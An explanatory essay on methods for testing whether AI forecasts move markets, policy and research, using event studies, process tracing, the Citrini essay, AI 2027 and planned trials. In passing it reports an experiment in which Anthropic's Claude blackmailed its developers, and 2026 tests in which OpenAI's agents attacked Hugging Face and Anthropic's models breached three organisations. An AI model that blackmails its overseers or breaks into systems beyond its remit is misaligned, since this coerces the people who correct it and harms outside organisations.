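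The difference in yields between open and closed model releases counts against the idea that yields fall because investors expect general AI sooner, since Metaculus forecasts moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in yields between releases that moved the forecast earlier and those that moved it later. Among closed models alone, the fall in yields seemed larger after forecasts moved earlier, as in Andrews and Farboodi's results, but the estimate was extremely imprecise. He split the releases in five ways, which increases the risk of a chance finding, but the difference between open and closed models had a p-value below 0.01, so it would remain significant after a correction for five tests.

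Shares of companies more exposed to AI also respond to model releases. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measured exposure by how closely a company's share price followed growth in the use of AI models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Over the five days around releases by leading AI companies, shares of the most exposed companies returned 1.7% more than those of the least exposed. After adjustment for other known patterns in share returns, the gap was 0.9% and marginally significant.

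These investors also learned about AI outside major releases. Borri and colleagues found that the most exposed companies gained 0.60% more per week than the least exposed over the whole period, and 0.34% more per week after excluding weeks with major releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the S&P 500 or in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, which is consistent with this result because some companies can outperform others without moving the market average.

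*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) studies news about harm from AI rather than model releases. It sorts 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles into four kinds of risk and tests whether companies more sensitive to each kind earned different returns. Only misinformation risk gave consistent results, which could be due to chance because the paper tested four kinds.

### The day after the Citrini essay

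Citrini published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Sunday, February 22, 2026, according to Bianet's *Citrini'nin 2028 senaryosu*. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, and the investor Alap Shah wrote it as a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, AI has replaced large numbers of office workers, unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% (Fortune, 2026). The preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Like auditors' warnings, the memo could still be influential even if it isn't presented as a prediction.

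On Monday, the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Dow Jones 1.7%, according to the Reuters report in Virginia Business, *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* (2026). A fund that holds software shares fell 4.8%, according to Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?*. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) reports that American Express fell 7.2%, Mastercard 5.8% and Visa 4.5%. In the essay, AI agents that shop for people avoid card fees by paying in digital currencies. DoorDash, which the essay used as an example of a middleman that AI could undercut, fell 6.6%, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu*. IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, according to Entrepreneur's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*.

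Shah said the reaction was larger than he had expected. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared it to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio drama about a Martian invasion. Journalists disagreed about the cause. Quartz pointed to wide press coverage that blamed the essay, while Newser cited new tariffs in its headline, *Dow Drops 822 Points After Trump Ramps Up New Tariffs*.

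Several pieces of news could have moved prices that day, and they would have hurt different companies.

| News | Shares it was likely to hurt |
|---|---|
| The Citrini essay | Software, payment and delivery companies, and some lenders |
| President Trump's increase in a global tariff from 10% to 15%, after the Supreme Court struck down earlier tariffs | Most of the market |
| An Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in code | Cybersecurity companies |
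| Anthropic's work on updating programs written in COBOL, an old computer language | IBM and other companies that maintain old systems |
| A winter storm that stopped most flights in New York | Airlines and travel companies |

The sell-off in software shares was also months old. By the end of that Monday, the software fund had lost about 35% since September. The S&P 500 had fallen more on February 12, by 1.6%, than it did that Monday. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that investors were selling companies they thought AI would hurt. Citrini had not yet published the essay, so investors didn't need it to start selling.

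The timing of Monday's fall in share prices doesn't show whether the essay caused it. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026), a broker's note from that afternoon, says that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and rose briefly before fears about AI pushed down software and then financial shares. By the opening, investors had had time to read both the essay and the tariff news. The essay may have spread more widely during the morning, but so may the news about Anthropic.

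### How to test the essay's influence

A researcher could compare the companies the essay named with similar companies it did not name. She would need to take the names from the essay itself, because press reports tend to list the companies whose shares fell. She would also need to calculate abnormal returns, because the tariff news affected the whole market.

Even so, the companies named in the essay might fall further than others because they already looked vulnerable to AI. They would probably also have done badly on earlier days of AI-related selling, such as February 12. Those days can serve as placebo days because the essay could not have affected them. The figures below are invented.

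| | Named companies | Similar unnamed companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 23 | −6.0% | −4.0% | −2.0 points |
| Average of earlier AI sell-offs | −3.5% | −2.5% | −1.0 point |

The simple gap on February 23 suggests that the essay lowered the named companies' shares by 2 points. Subtracting the usual gap leaves 1 point. This could still understate the essay's total effect, because readers might also sell shares in unnamed companies to which the same argument applied. If the essay lowered every payment company's shares by 4%, comparing the named companies with the unnamed ones would show no effect.

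Statistical significance would be hard to reach because the share prices of companies like Visa and Mastercard usually move together. Suppose the gap on February 23 was larger than on any of 12 earlier sell-off days. If the essay had no effect and the 13 days were otherwise alike, the chance that February 23 would have the largest gap would be 1 in 13, or about 8%.

The researcher could then check whether prices recovered. Asianet Newsable's *Visa, Mastercard, AmEx Could Be Gutted By AI ‘Agentic Commerce’ Threat* reports that the three card companies' shares rose slightly overnight, but one night is too short to show much. A rebound could also have been caused by the detailed rebuttal that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published within days, or by Nvidia's earnings report, which was due on Wednesday. United Airlines could quickly deny in 2008 that it had gone bankrupt again, but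 nobody could prove in February 2026 that a story about 2028 was false. A price that stayed low might reflect a lasting mistake, a sound argument or later bad news.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes an event study of the same days but attributes the price movements to Anthropic's COBOL announcements. Its sample has eight companies that maintain old computer systems, sixteen financial companies (banks, insurers and payment companies) that depend on such systems, and seven technology companies for comparison. The study treats the news coverage on February 23 and the market reaction on February 24 as one shock, so it can't separate the effect of the announcements from that of the essay.

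Its reasoning does suggest a useful test. If AI makes old systems cheaper to replace, the companies that maintain them should lose business, but the banks and payment companies that use them should save money. The essay instead gave investors a reason to sell shares in payment companies and lenders. IBM's fall fits the COBOL explanation. Financial companies fell more than any other sector that day, which fits the essay better, although worries about tariffs and the economy could also have hurt them.

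### From prices to real investment

None of these studies shows that AI forecasts or releases changed how much companies invested. Andrews and Farboodi measured yields, share prices and trading volumes, but not spending on factories, research or data centres. Their yield results suggest only a small direct effect on investment. A company that borrows $1 billion at a rate 0.1 percentage points lower saves $1 million a year, which would rarely change its decision about whether to build something.

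Björkegren suggests that yields may rise after open releases because more kinds of company can then build on AI and want to borrow to do so. He did not test this explanation with data on borrowing or spending. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* finds that companies whose shares were more sensitive to misinformation news had faster growth in assets. This finding describes the companies but does not show that the news made them grow.

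Most of the documented responses to the Citrini essay are things people said or wrote. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said that his industry had to adapt to AI-driven commerce. Shah told Bloomberg that governments should consider taxing windfall gains from AI. The asset manager Aberdeen added a scenario called "AI eats all the jobs" to its economic outlook, and says in its *Global Macro Research* that the essay inspired the scenario. Aberdeen's acknowledgment is good evidence that the essay influenced professional analysis, but the firm may not have moved any money as a result.

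In the essay's scenario, the S&P 500 keeps rising and approaches 8,000 in October 2026 before it collapses. The actual index fell to about 6,839 on February 23, so if the essay caused any of that fall, it initially moved the market away from the path it described.

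## Tracing AI forecasts into policy and research

AI forecasts may also influence what governments do and what researchers work on. These decisions have no daily price, and there is usually only one decision to explain, so investigators use process tracing, which reconstructs how a decision was made from documents and testimony. The most useful evidence would probably exist if the forecast mattered and probably wouldn't if it didn't.

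Suppose a government doubles its budget for AI safety research six months after a famous forecast. The forecast mattered if the government would not have doubled the budget without it. Other causes may have mattered too. The political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that a cold and a bright light can both contribute to one sneeze (*Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, 2014). So the forecast could have mattered even if ministers were already worried about AI, since it may have persuaded only people who were already worried.

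### Weighing a document

The table lists some things a researcher might find in the government's archive. The percentages are invented, and in practice she would have to estimate them.

| Finding | Chance of finding it if the forecast mattered | Chance if it did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memo summarises the forecast for the minister before the decision | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Officials add the increase to a draft budget days after that memo | 40% | 5% | 8 |
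| The minister testifies that the forecast was a reason | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| The published budget cites the forecast | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| A draft from before the forecast already contains the increase | 5% | 50% | 0.1 |

Bayes' rule turns these ratios into a conclusion:

odds after the finding = odds before it × ratio

If she starts with a 30% chance that the forecast mattered, the odds are 30:70. The memo triples them to 90:70, a probability of 90/160, or about 56%. If she then finds that officials added the increase days after the memo, the odds rise to 720:70, or 91%. If she instead finds that the increase was already in an older draft, they fall to 9:70, or 11%.

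Process tracers call a finding like the redrafted budget a smoking gun, because finding it strongly supports an explanation, while not finding it weakens the explanation only slightly. In Bennett's example, a smoking gun raises the probability of an explanation from 40% to 73%, and failing to find it lowers the probability to 36%. A hoop test checks a condition the explanation has to meet, such as the forecast having reached somebody in government before the decision. An explanation that fails this test is almost certainly wrong, but passing it adds little support. A report for EBA (2021), a Swedish body that evaluates foreign aid, describes workshop participants who confused the two tests, so it is worth writing the probabilities down.

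Multiplying the ratios works only if the findings are independent. If the minister's testimony comes from rereading the memo, counting both would exaggerate the evidence. Failing to find a memo would lower the 30% probability to about 18% if the archive is complete, but only to 29% if the government releases just a tenth of its memos.

IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* notes that the method can explain how a cause produced a result but can't estimate an intervention's net effect. A researcher could be certain that the forecast mattered and still not know whether the budget would have risen by 10% or by 90% without it.

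### From a mention to a decision

Evidence that a forecast influenced a decision comes in roughly five grades.

| Grade | Example | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mention | An official says she has read the forecast | She may have ignored it |
| 2. Citation | A policy document cites it | Staff may have added it to support a decision already made |
| 3. Stated reason | An official says the forecast is why she acted | She may prefer this reason to the real one |
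| 4. Decision changed after reading | Drafts differ before and after she read it | Something else may have happened that week |
| 5. Decision that rivals can't explain | The policy copies a detail found only in the forecast | The detail may not have affected the main decision |

An error in the forecast would be especially useful for reaching the top grade. If a forecaster miscalculates the computing power a dangerous model would need, and a government then adopts the same wrong number as a legal threshold, officials are unlikely to have arrived at it independently. By comparison, Aberdeen's acknowledgment that the Citrini essay inspired one of its economic scenarios is a stated reason.

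Researchers often count citations because they are easy to find. *Powerful Predictions*, a blogger's investigation of how organisations use AI forecasts, identifies three policy documents that cite Epoch AI, an institute that researches AI trends: a British discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, a European Union guide to its rules on general-purpose models, and the Dutch government's plan for generative AI. The blogger suggests that Epoch's work may have informed the amount of training computation above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. If so, the EU citation could matter more than a hundred in academic papers. A citation count would weight them all equally and would miss any official who used the research without citing it.

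A document can also cite a forecast that had no influence on its recommendation. AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent, came out in April 2025. On April 3, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025) cited it as a new argument for national security audits of advanced AI systems, which the group had already recommended to the Trump administration.

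Changes in a forecast's citation count need to be compared with changes in the total number of papers on the subject. If policy papers citing a forecast double from 100 to 200 while all policy papers on AI triple from 1,000 to 3,000, the share citing it falls from 10% to under 7%. Citation counts are better evidence of who has heard of a forecast than of who acted on it.

### AI 2027 and the vice president

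The best-known reader of AI 2027 is the US vice president, JD Vance. In the May 2025 interview *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, the journalist Ross Douthat asked him about the dangers of AI. Vance said he was worried and had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". He didn't name the paper, but Douthat's previous guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027 (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, 2025).

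This is the strongest documentary evidence of AI 2027's influence on government, though it is only a mention. It shows that the forecast reached Vance, one of the most powerful people in the country. Axios' *First look* (2026) and Rodriguez and Cox also report that he read AI 2027, but if they rely on the same interview, they add no new evidence.

The rest of the interview gives little sign that AI 2027 changed Vance's mind. He expected AI to let truck drivers work better hours, not to replace them. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI that seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Vance was answering Douthat's question, so his discussing a pause is not much evidence that the scenario influenced him. The scenario also describes a race between countries, so it could have strengthened his fear of falling behind. The main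 rival explanation for that fear is that American officials had worried about competition with China for years.

Members of Congress also began to take extreme AI risks more seriously. At a House committee hearing on June 25, 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a film clip that he attributed to *The Matrix* and described its "rogue AI army" as a form of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (U.S. Congress (2025)). He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act. The newsletter Transformer's account of the hearing, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, mentions a recent experiment in which Anthropic's Claude blackmailed its developers, but does not mention AI 2027.

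Representative Nathaniel Moran asked about AI systems that do their own research, which is the central idea of AI 2027, but he could have learned about it elsewhere. At the same hearing, Jack Clark of Anthropic testified that powerful AI could be "buildable by late 2026 or early 2027", according to the blogger thezvi in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Lawmakers who came to expect AGI soon might have been responding to Clark's forecast, to AI 2027 or to chatbots they had used themselves.

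Comparisons over longer periods are even less informative. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* (2025), a report on a hearing that September, observes that ten years earlier nobody in Washington would have taken seriously a forecast of human-level AI by 2029. AI improved enormously in those ten years, so officials might have changed their minds without reading any forecasts.

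### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, an essay series from June 2024, argued that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that the US government would end up running a project to build it. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI.

Of the official documents, the commission's recommendation most strongly suggests that the essay had an influence, because it came five months after the essay and proposed something similar. On that evidence alone, it ranks no higher than a mention. The main rival explanation is that the commission may have reached the idea without the essay, since Congress created it to study competition with China and people often invoke the Manhattan Project when they want the government to win a technological race. Staff drafts could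 help decide between the two explanations. If a draft from May 2024 contained the proposal, the published essay can't have inspired it.

Later uses of a phrase are even harder to trace. At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Ritchie Torres asked Clark about the "Manhattan Project framing" of AI. By then, Torres could have picked up the phrase from the commission, the essay or the press.

Aschenbrenner also founded an investment fund named after the essay. The fund's trades show that he was willing to act on his forecast, but he could have made the same trades without publishing it. The essay influenced investment only if other people invested because they had read it. His time at OpenAI or his personal contacts may have attracted some of them instead. A letter in which an investor gave the essay as the reason for investing would be grade 3 evidence. Evidence that an investor had turned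 him down before reading the essay and invested afterward would be stronger.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures existing models, and becomes a forecast only when someone extends the trend into the future.

Governments and companies both use METR's numbers. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) put the doubling time at about four months. Anthropic added that if the trend holds, in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks. Both publications are grade 2 evidence. The main rival explanation is that both organisations test AI models themselves and would have known about the rapid progress anyway. They may have used METR's numbers as a convenient way to describe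 it to other people.

The evidence of influence on research is stronger. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, says on its blog that time horizons "play a large role" in its newer forecasting model. The model is mathematical, so anyone who can run it can enter a slower time-horizon trend and see how far the predicted dates move. This gives a measure of METR's influence on the forecast that can't be calculated for a minister's decisions.

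The project has also said that it overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. It explained that a METR study suggesting that AI slowed them down had not yet come out when it published AI 2027. It later thought that programmers did not reach the speed-up it had assumed for early 2025 until late 2025. This is close to grade 4, since the project gives both the old estimate and the reason for revising it. But the study influenced the project by measuring what had already happened, not by making a forecast.

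### A research institute changes course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years on the technical problem of making advanced AI safe. According to *Powerful Predictions*, it changed strategy in 2023 because advanced AI seemed likely to arrive before that research could succeed. It turned to public communication and policy, including an "off switch" that would let governments shut down dangerous projects.

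This is grade 3 evidence, although it is secondhand. It concerns a large decision, and the stated reason makes sense, because a research programme that needs 20 years is little use if only five remain. If the off switch ever delayed AI, it would help make the short-timeline forecasts self-defeating.

The main rival explanation is that MIRI's research was going badly. An institute that had lost hope in its technical work might have abandoned it even if it expected AI to take 30 years. ChatGPT had also made politicians and the public more interested in AI, so there was more to gain from talking to them. To separate these explanations, a researcher could look for other groups that came to expect AI just as soon but thought their technical work was going well. If those groups continued their technical work, short timelines alone were probably not enough to change MIRI's plans.

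Even if short timelines were decisive for MIRI, its staff may not have got them from a published forecast. They had thought about AI for longer than almost anyone and could form their own view by watching new models come out. A researcher would need to find a particular forecast that changed their estimate. Otherwise, the evidence shows only that people act on what they expect.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

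Between July and September 2026, several prominent people called for slower development of the most advanced AI. New forecasts, rapid improvements in AI models and security incidents at AI companies came at about the same time, so it is very hard to tell what prompted the calls.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announce a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres |
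| May 5 | Axios reports that the White House may vet new AI models before release |
| July 9 | The AI Futures Project calls for delaying superintelligence to 2040 |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack the AI company Hugging Face during a test |
| July 30 | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during tests |
| September 3 | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model |
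| September 12 | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slower pace |

OpenAI described the July attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and the Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure. Amodei made his call in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed.

Dates can rule out some explanations. The attack on Hugging Face can't have caused the bill in March or the AI Futures Project's essay on July 9. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the bill as a "reasonable pause" to ensure the safety of humanity. The first finding in the draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), is that leading experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. This finding gives a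 reason for the bill, but it cites warnings in general and not any particular forecast. Sanders also objected to billionaires controlling the technology, so he might have proposed a moratorium without the warnings.

Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on AI 2027, helped write the July 9 essay, so it is not independent evidence of AI 2027's influence. The essay proposes that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown. The year 2040 is what the writers want, not what they expect without a deal. Kokotajlo told Axios that he thought it was right to recommend the plan even if its audience would probably not listen. If governments adopted the plan, AI 2027 would have helped prevent the outcome it predicted.

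By September 12, Amodei could have been responding to forecasts, new models, or the security incidents. Suppose there was a 20% chance that he would publish such an essay that month, whichever of the three had persuaded him. The likelihood ratio between any two explanations is then 1, so the date doesn't help a researcher choose between them.

Narrowing the window would not help much. AI companies released major models about every three weeks in 2025, and forecasts come out even more often. Almost any announcement therefore follows soon after both a new model and a new forecast.

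The three causes also affect one another. More capable models can break into more systems, which makes incidents more likely, and they lead forecasters to predict superintelligence sooner. An incident may then prompt people to reconsider forecasts they had ignored. Suppose Amodei would have written his essay only if he had both read a worrying forecast and seen his own company's models breach other organisations. Both would then have been necessary, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the credit belongs to the forecast.

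New technology can change many officials' minds. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local elected officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Capability gains are therefore a serious alternative to forecasts as an explanation for later policy changes. But the researchers can't rule out other influences, and prominent warnings about AI also appeared in the spring of 2023.

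Press accounts also suggest that the technology itself, rather than a forecast, prompted the White House's plans. Axios ran the headline *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) a year after Vance said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. But a headline is weak evidence of why officials acted, because journalists may find a new model easier to write about than a memo.

A decision's content is often better evidence of a forecast's influence than its date. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). OpenAI's own agents had just attacked another company, which explains the pause much better than a forecast about 2027 does. Forecasts might still have made OpenAI's managers more willing to pause training.

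Amodei's essay is more ambiguous. He wrote that AI's improvement of itself "is starting to happen across the industry". That is a claim about current technology, but it is frightening mainly because of forecasts about where self-improvement leads. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies, and global cooperation. The AI Futures Project had also asked for outside scrutiny and an international deal. But these ideas were not new, and Representative Seth Moulton had suggested an agreement like the Geneva Conventions at the June 2025 hearing. The overlap would be much stronger evidence of influence if Amodei had copied something unique to the July essay, such as its target of 2040.

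Amodei's drafts and messages would help more than any public document. A draft from early July would rule out the Hugging Face attack as his reason for starting to write, but he could still have been responding to forecasts, to new models or to incidents that Anthropic had not yet disclosed.

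## Designing a test for an AI forecast

Most experiments on AI forecasts measure only beliefs and intentions, and documents seldom show what would have happened without a forecast. Someone about to publish a forecast could get better evidence by planning a comparison in advance. She would need to pick an outcome that the forecast might change and a group that shows what would have happened without it.

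| | Outcome to measure | Best comparison group | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Share of a venture fund's new money that goes to AI companies | Similar funds that get a briefing a year later | A few large companies do most of the spending |
| Policy | Whether an office adopts a specific measure, such as a plan for AI emergencies | Similar offices that get no briefing | Those offices can read the forecast in the press |
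| Research | Share of grant applications on a topic the forecast makes more urgent | Laboratories in the same field that get no briefing | New AI models change research plans at the same time |

The largest investors matter most and are the hardest to study. Suppose four companies build most of the world's data centres, and the forecaster briefs two of them at random. There are only six possible pairs, so a random draw would pick the two biggest spenders one time in six even if the briefings had no effect. The p-value therefore can't fall below about 17%. The companies also watch one another. If a briefed company builds more and its rivals copy it, the gap between them shrinks even though the briefing worked. A trial with 200 venture funds would avoid the small sample, but it would show little about the four companies.

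Comparing total spending before and after the forecast works badly when spending is rising steeply. If spending grew by 50% to $100 billion in the year before the forecast and reached $170 billion in the year after, a researcher who had expected another 50% would attribute $20 billion to the forecast. Another who had expected 70% growth because new models had just come out would attribute none of the spending to it.

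A forecast's effect on policy is hard to test because everyone can read the forecast on the day it comes out. The forecaster can't randomise access to it, but she can randomise who gets a personal briefing. The test then measures the added effect of a briefing, which may be much smaller than the effect of publication itself. City governments, state agencies and individual legislators' offices are better subjects than national governments because there are more of them.

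Researchers' grant applications are a better early measure than their papers, which may take years to appear. Comparing AI safety with another field would not help much, since a new model released in the same month as the forecast may also attract people to AI safety. Briefing only some laboratories within a field and comparing them with the rest avoids this problem, though briefed researchers may tell colleagues at the other laboratories about the forecast.

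### How large an effect a trial can detect

A planned trial should have a good chance of detecting an effect of realistic size. Researchers call that chance statistical power and usually aim for 80%. The smallest effect that meets this standard is

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of offices in the two groups and s is the standard deviation of the outcome. Everything after the 2.8 is the standard error of the difference between the groups. A difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the trial to pass that test 80% of the time, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.

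When the outcome is yes or no, s is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of yes outcomes. If 20% of offices would adopt a measure anyway, s is 0.4. With 100 offices briefed and 100 not, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 × 0.4 × √0.02, or about 16 percentage points, so the briefing would have to raise adoption from 20% to about 36%. Detecting a rise of 10 points takes about 250 offices per group, and 5 points takes about 1,000.

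These numbers hold only if every invited office attends and no other office hears the forecast. The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* advises dividing the minimum detectable effect by the share of people who take part. If 40% of the invited offices attend, the minimum detectable effect rises from 16 points to 40. Press coverage also raises it. If all the invited offices attend but half of the comparison offices have already read the forecast, the minimum detectable effect is 32 points.

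Randomising whole laboratories also reduces statistical power, because colleagues tend to make similar choices. With ten researchers in each laboratory and a correlation of only 0.1 between their outcomes, the minimum detectable effect rises by about 40%, according to the World Bank.

### The trial with Brazilian mayors

The best model for a policy trial is an experiment at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in Brasília in late 2016. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. The other 937 got no invitation. The instructor presented randomised trials of letters reminding people to pay their taxes, and handed out a short written summary.

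Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent such reminders. They reached at least one official in 81% of the municipalities. About 32% of municipalities in the comparison group sent reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 21.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the researchers used the invitation as an instrument for attendance. The invitation raised the use of reminders by about 4 percentage points. Even with 1,818 mayors, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of attendance only if that effect was at least about 15 points (2.8 times the standard error of 5.3).

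Other results make it more likely that the effect was real. Mayors and tax officials gave similar answers in separate interviews. Officials in municipalities whose mayors attended the session also had more accurate beliefs about how well reminders work. The session did not cover buying supplies online, and it had no effect on whether municipalities did so.

An AI forecast would probably be harder for a mayor to act on than the research on reminder letters. The letters are cheap, and a mayor could take the example from the session and order them without much opposition. A forecast that AI will replace many office workers by 2032 does not include an action for a mayor to take. If the briefing adds a recommendation, any effect may come from the recommendation alone. Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without the research would have worked as well. A trial of an AI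 forecast could include a third group that hears only the recommendation. With 250 offices per group, the trial would need 750 offices.

Officials may also doubt a forecast more than the results of finished trials. In a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, Hjort and colleagues found that about a quarter did not change their beliefs after seeing a study's results. The others gave more weight to larger studies, but a forecast about AI has no sample size they could judge it by. The trial should therefore measure officials' expected dates before and after the briefing.

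### What forecasters can arrange before publication

The easiest design is to randomise the order of briefings. A forecaster who plans to brief 200 offices can draw lots, brief half in the first month and the rest six months later. Every office eventually hears the forecast, so little is lost apart from time. But the comparison ends when the second half gets its briefing, so the trial misses slower effects. The Brazilian researchers waited more than a year, by which time an AI forecast might be out of date. Some officials are too important to keep waiting, so the forecaster should brief them at once and leave them out of the trial.

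A forecaster could also stagger publication by region or language. With six languages, there are 20 ways to choose the three that come first, so the p-value can't be lower than 5%, however strong the result. With eight languages, there are 70 ways to choose four, which lowers the limit to 1.4%. Some readers would get a possibly important warning late. I doubt this design would work well for AI forecasts, because anyone can machine-translate the English version. At best, it would measure the effect of press coverage in people's own language, and miss the effect on investors and officials who read English.

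Sealed forecasts are more promising when there are many similar targets. Suppose a forecaster predicts the share of firms that will use AI in each of 100 industries. She deposits all 100 forecasts with a third party and publishes 50 of them, chosen at random. The figures below are invented averages.

| | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 50% | 46% | −4 points |
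| Sealed | 50% | 43% | −7 points |

The sealed forecasts show how far off the forecasts would have been without publication, so the estimated influence is −4 − (−7) = +3 points. The published forecasts were partly self-fulfilling, although still too high. But if the errors have a standard deviation of 12 points, the minimum detectable effect is 6.7 points, and this trial would usually fail to detect an influence of 3 points.

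Readers don't see half of the forecasts, which may be a serious drawback if firms need them. The design also fails if a published forecast for banking changes what insurers do. And it can't measure how a forecast of when general AI will arrive affects the arrival date, because there is only one such date. A forecaster could still seal her guess of what would happen if she published nothing, but once she published her forecast, no one could observe whether that guess was right.

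Finally, before publication, she can register the reactions she expects, including who will react, how and by when, as well as some outcomes that should not change. This might take a few days. If Citrini's writers had registered a list of the companies they expected to fall after their essay, and similar companies they did not, researchers would not have to choose the comparison after seeing the prices. Registration doesn't show what would have happened without the forecast, though. A forecaster who correctly predicts that a parliament will pass an AI law may have known that the law was coming anyway.

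### Hinton and the radiologists

A well-known 2016 forecast shows how much is lost without such planning. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped create modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Hinton later said that he had meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie, *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*).

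Gans separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice about training. The prediction could reduce the number of trainees, but this would not help it come true, since students who avoid radiology do not make AI any better at reading scans. If Hinton influenced students, a smaller share of them should have applied to radiology than would have otherwise. Using the share also compares radiology with all other specialties at once.

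| | US medical seniors choosing radiology |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Almost 7% |
| 2013 | 4.8% |
| 2016 | (Hinton's statement) |
| 2023 | 5.9% |

The figures before 2016 come from *How Competitive Is the Match for Radiology Residency?* The last figure comes from Radiology Business (2023), which reports that it was the highest since 2010. The share fell sharply before Hinton spoke and recovered afterwards. US applications to diagnostic radiology were about 39% higher in the 2017–18 cycle than in 2014–15. But interest had swung so widely before 2016 that nobody can say how it would have changed if he hadn't spoken.

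In Canada, the share of applicants who made radiology their first choice fell from 4.5% in 2010 to 3.1% in 2020. Canadians could read Hinton's statement as easily as Americans could, so the difference between the countries suggests that other things, such as pay and job openings, mattered a lot.

Comparing radiology with only one other specialty can give an absurd answer. *Residency Match Trends, Racial Disparity, and Matching Amid a Pandemic* (Vassantachart, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of US applicants who preferred radiation oncology, which treats cancer with radiation, fell by 30% between 2017 and 2020. *Diversity in radiology* reports that diagnostic radiology had between 2,274 and 2,577 applicants a year from 2017 to 2021. A difference-in-differences comparison of the two specialties could suggest that Hinton had attracted students to radiology.

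Hospitals did not take Hinton's advice. Most US radiologists start specialist training in their second year after medical school. Hospitals offered 965 of these second-year posts in 2019, 990 in 2020 and, according to AuntMinnie (2026), 1,083 in 2026. They might have added more without the forecast. Radiology posts grew by 2.6% in 2020, while posts in all specialties grew by 5.9%. However, NRMP's *Results and Data* (2020), the annual report of the body that matches new doctors to training posts, shows that 908 of the 2,071 extra posts across all specialties came from osteopathic programmes moving into a common accreditation system. Without those programmes, overall growth was about 3.5%. Radiology also grew more slowly than other specialties from 1991 to 2023 (65% against 104%), so one slower year is not evidence of Hinton's influence.

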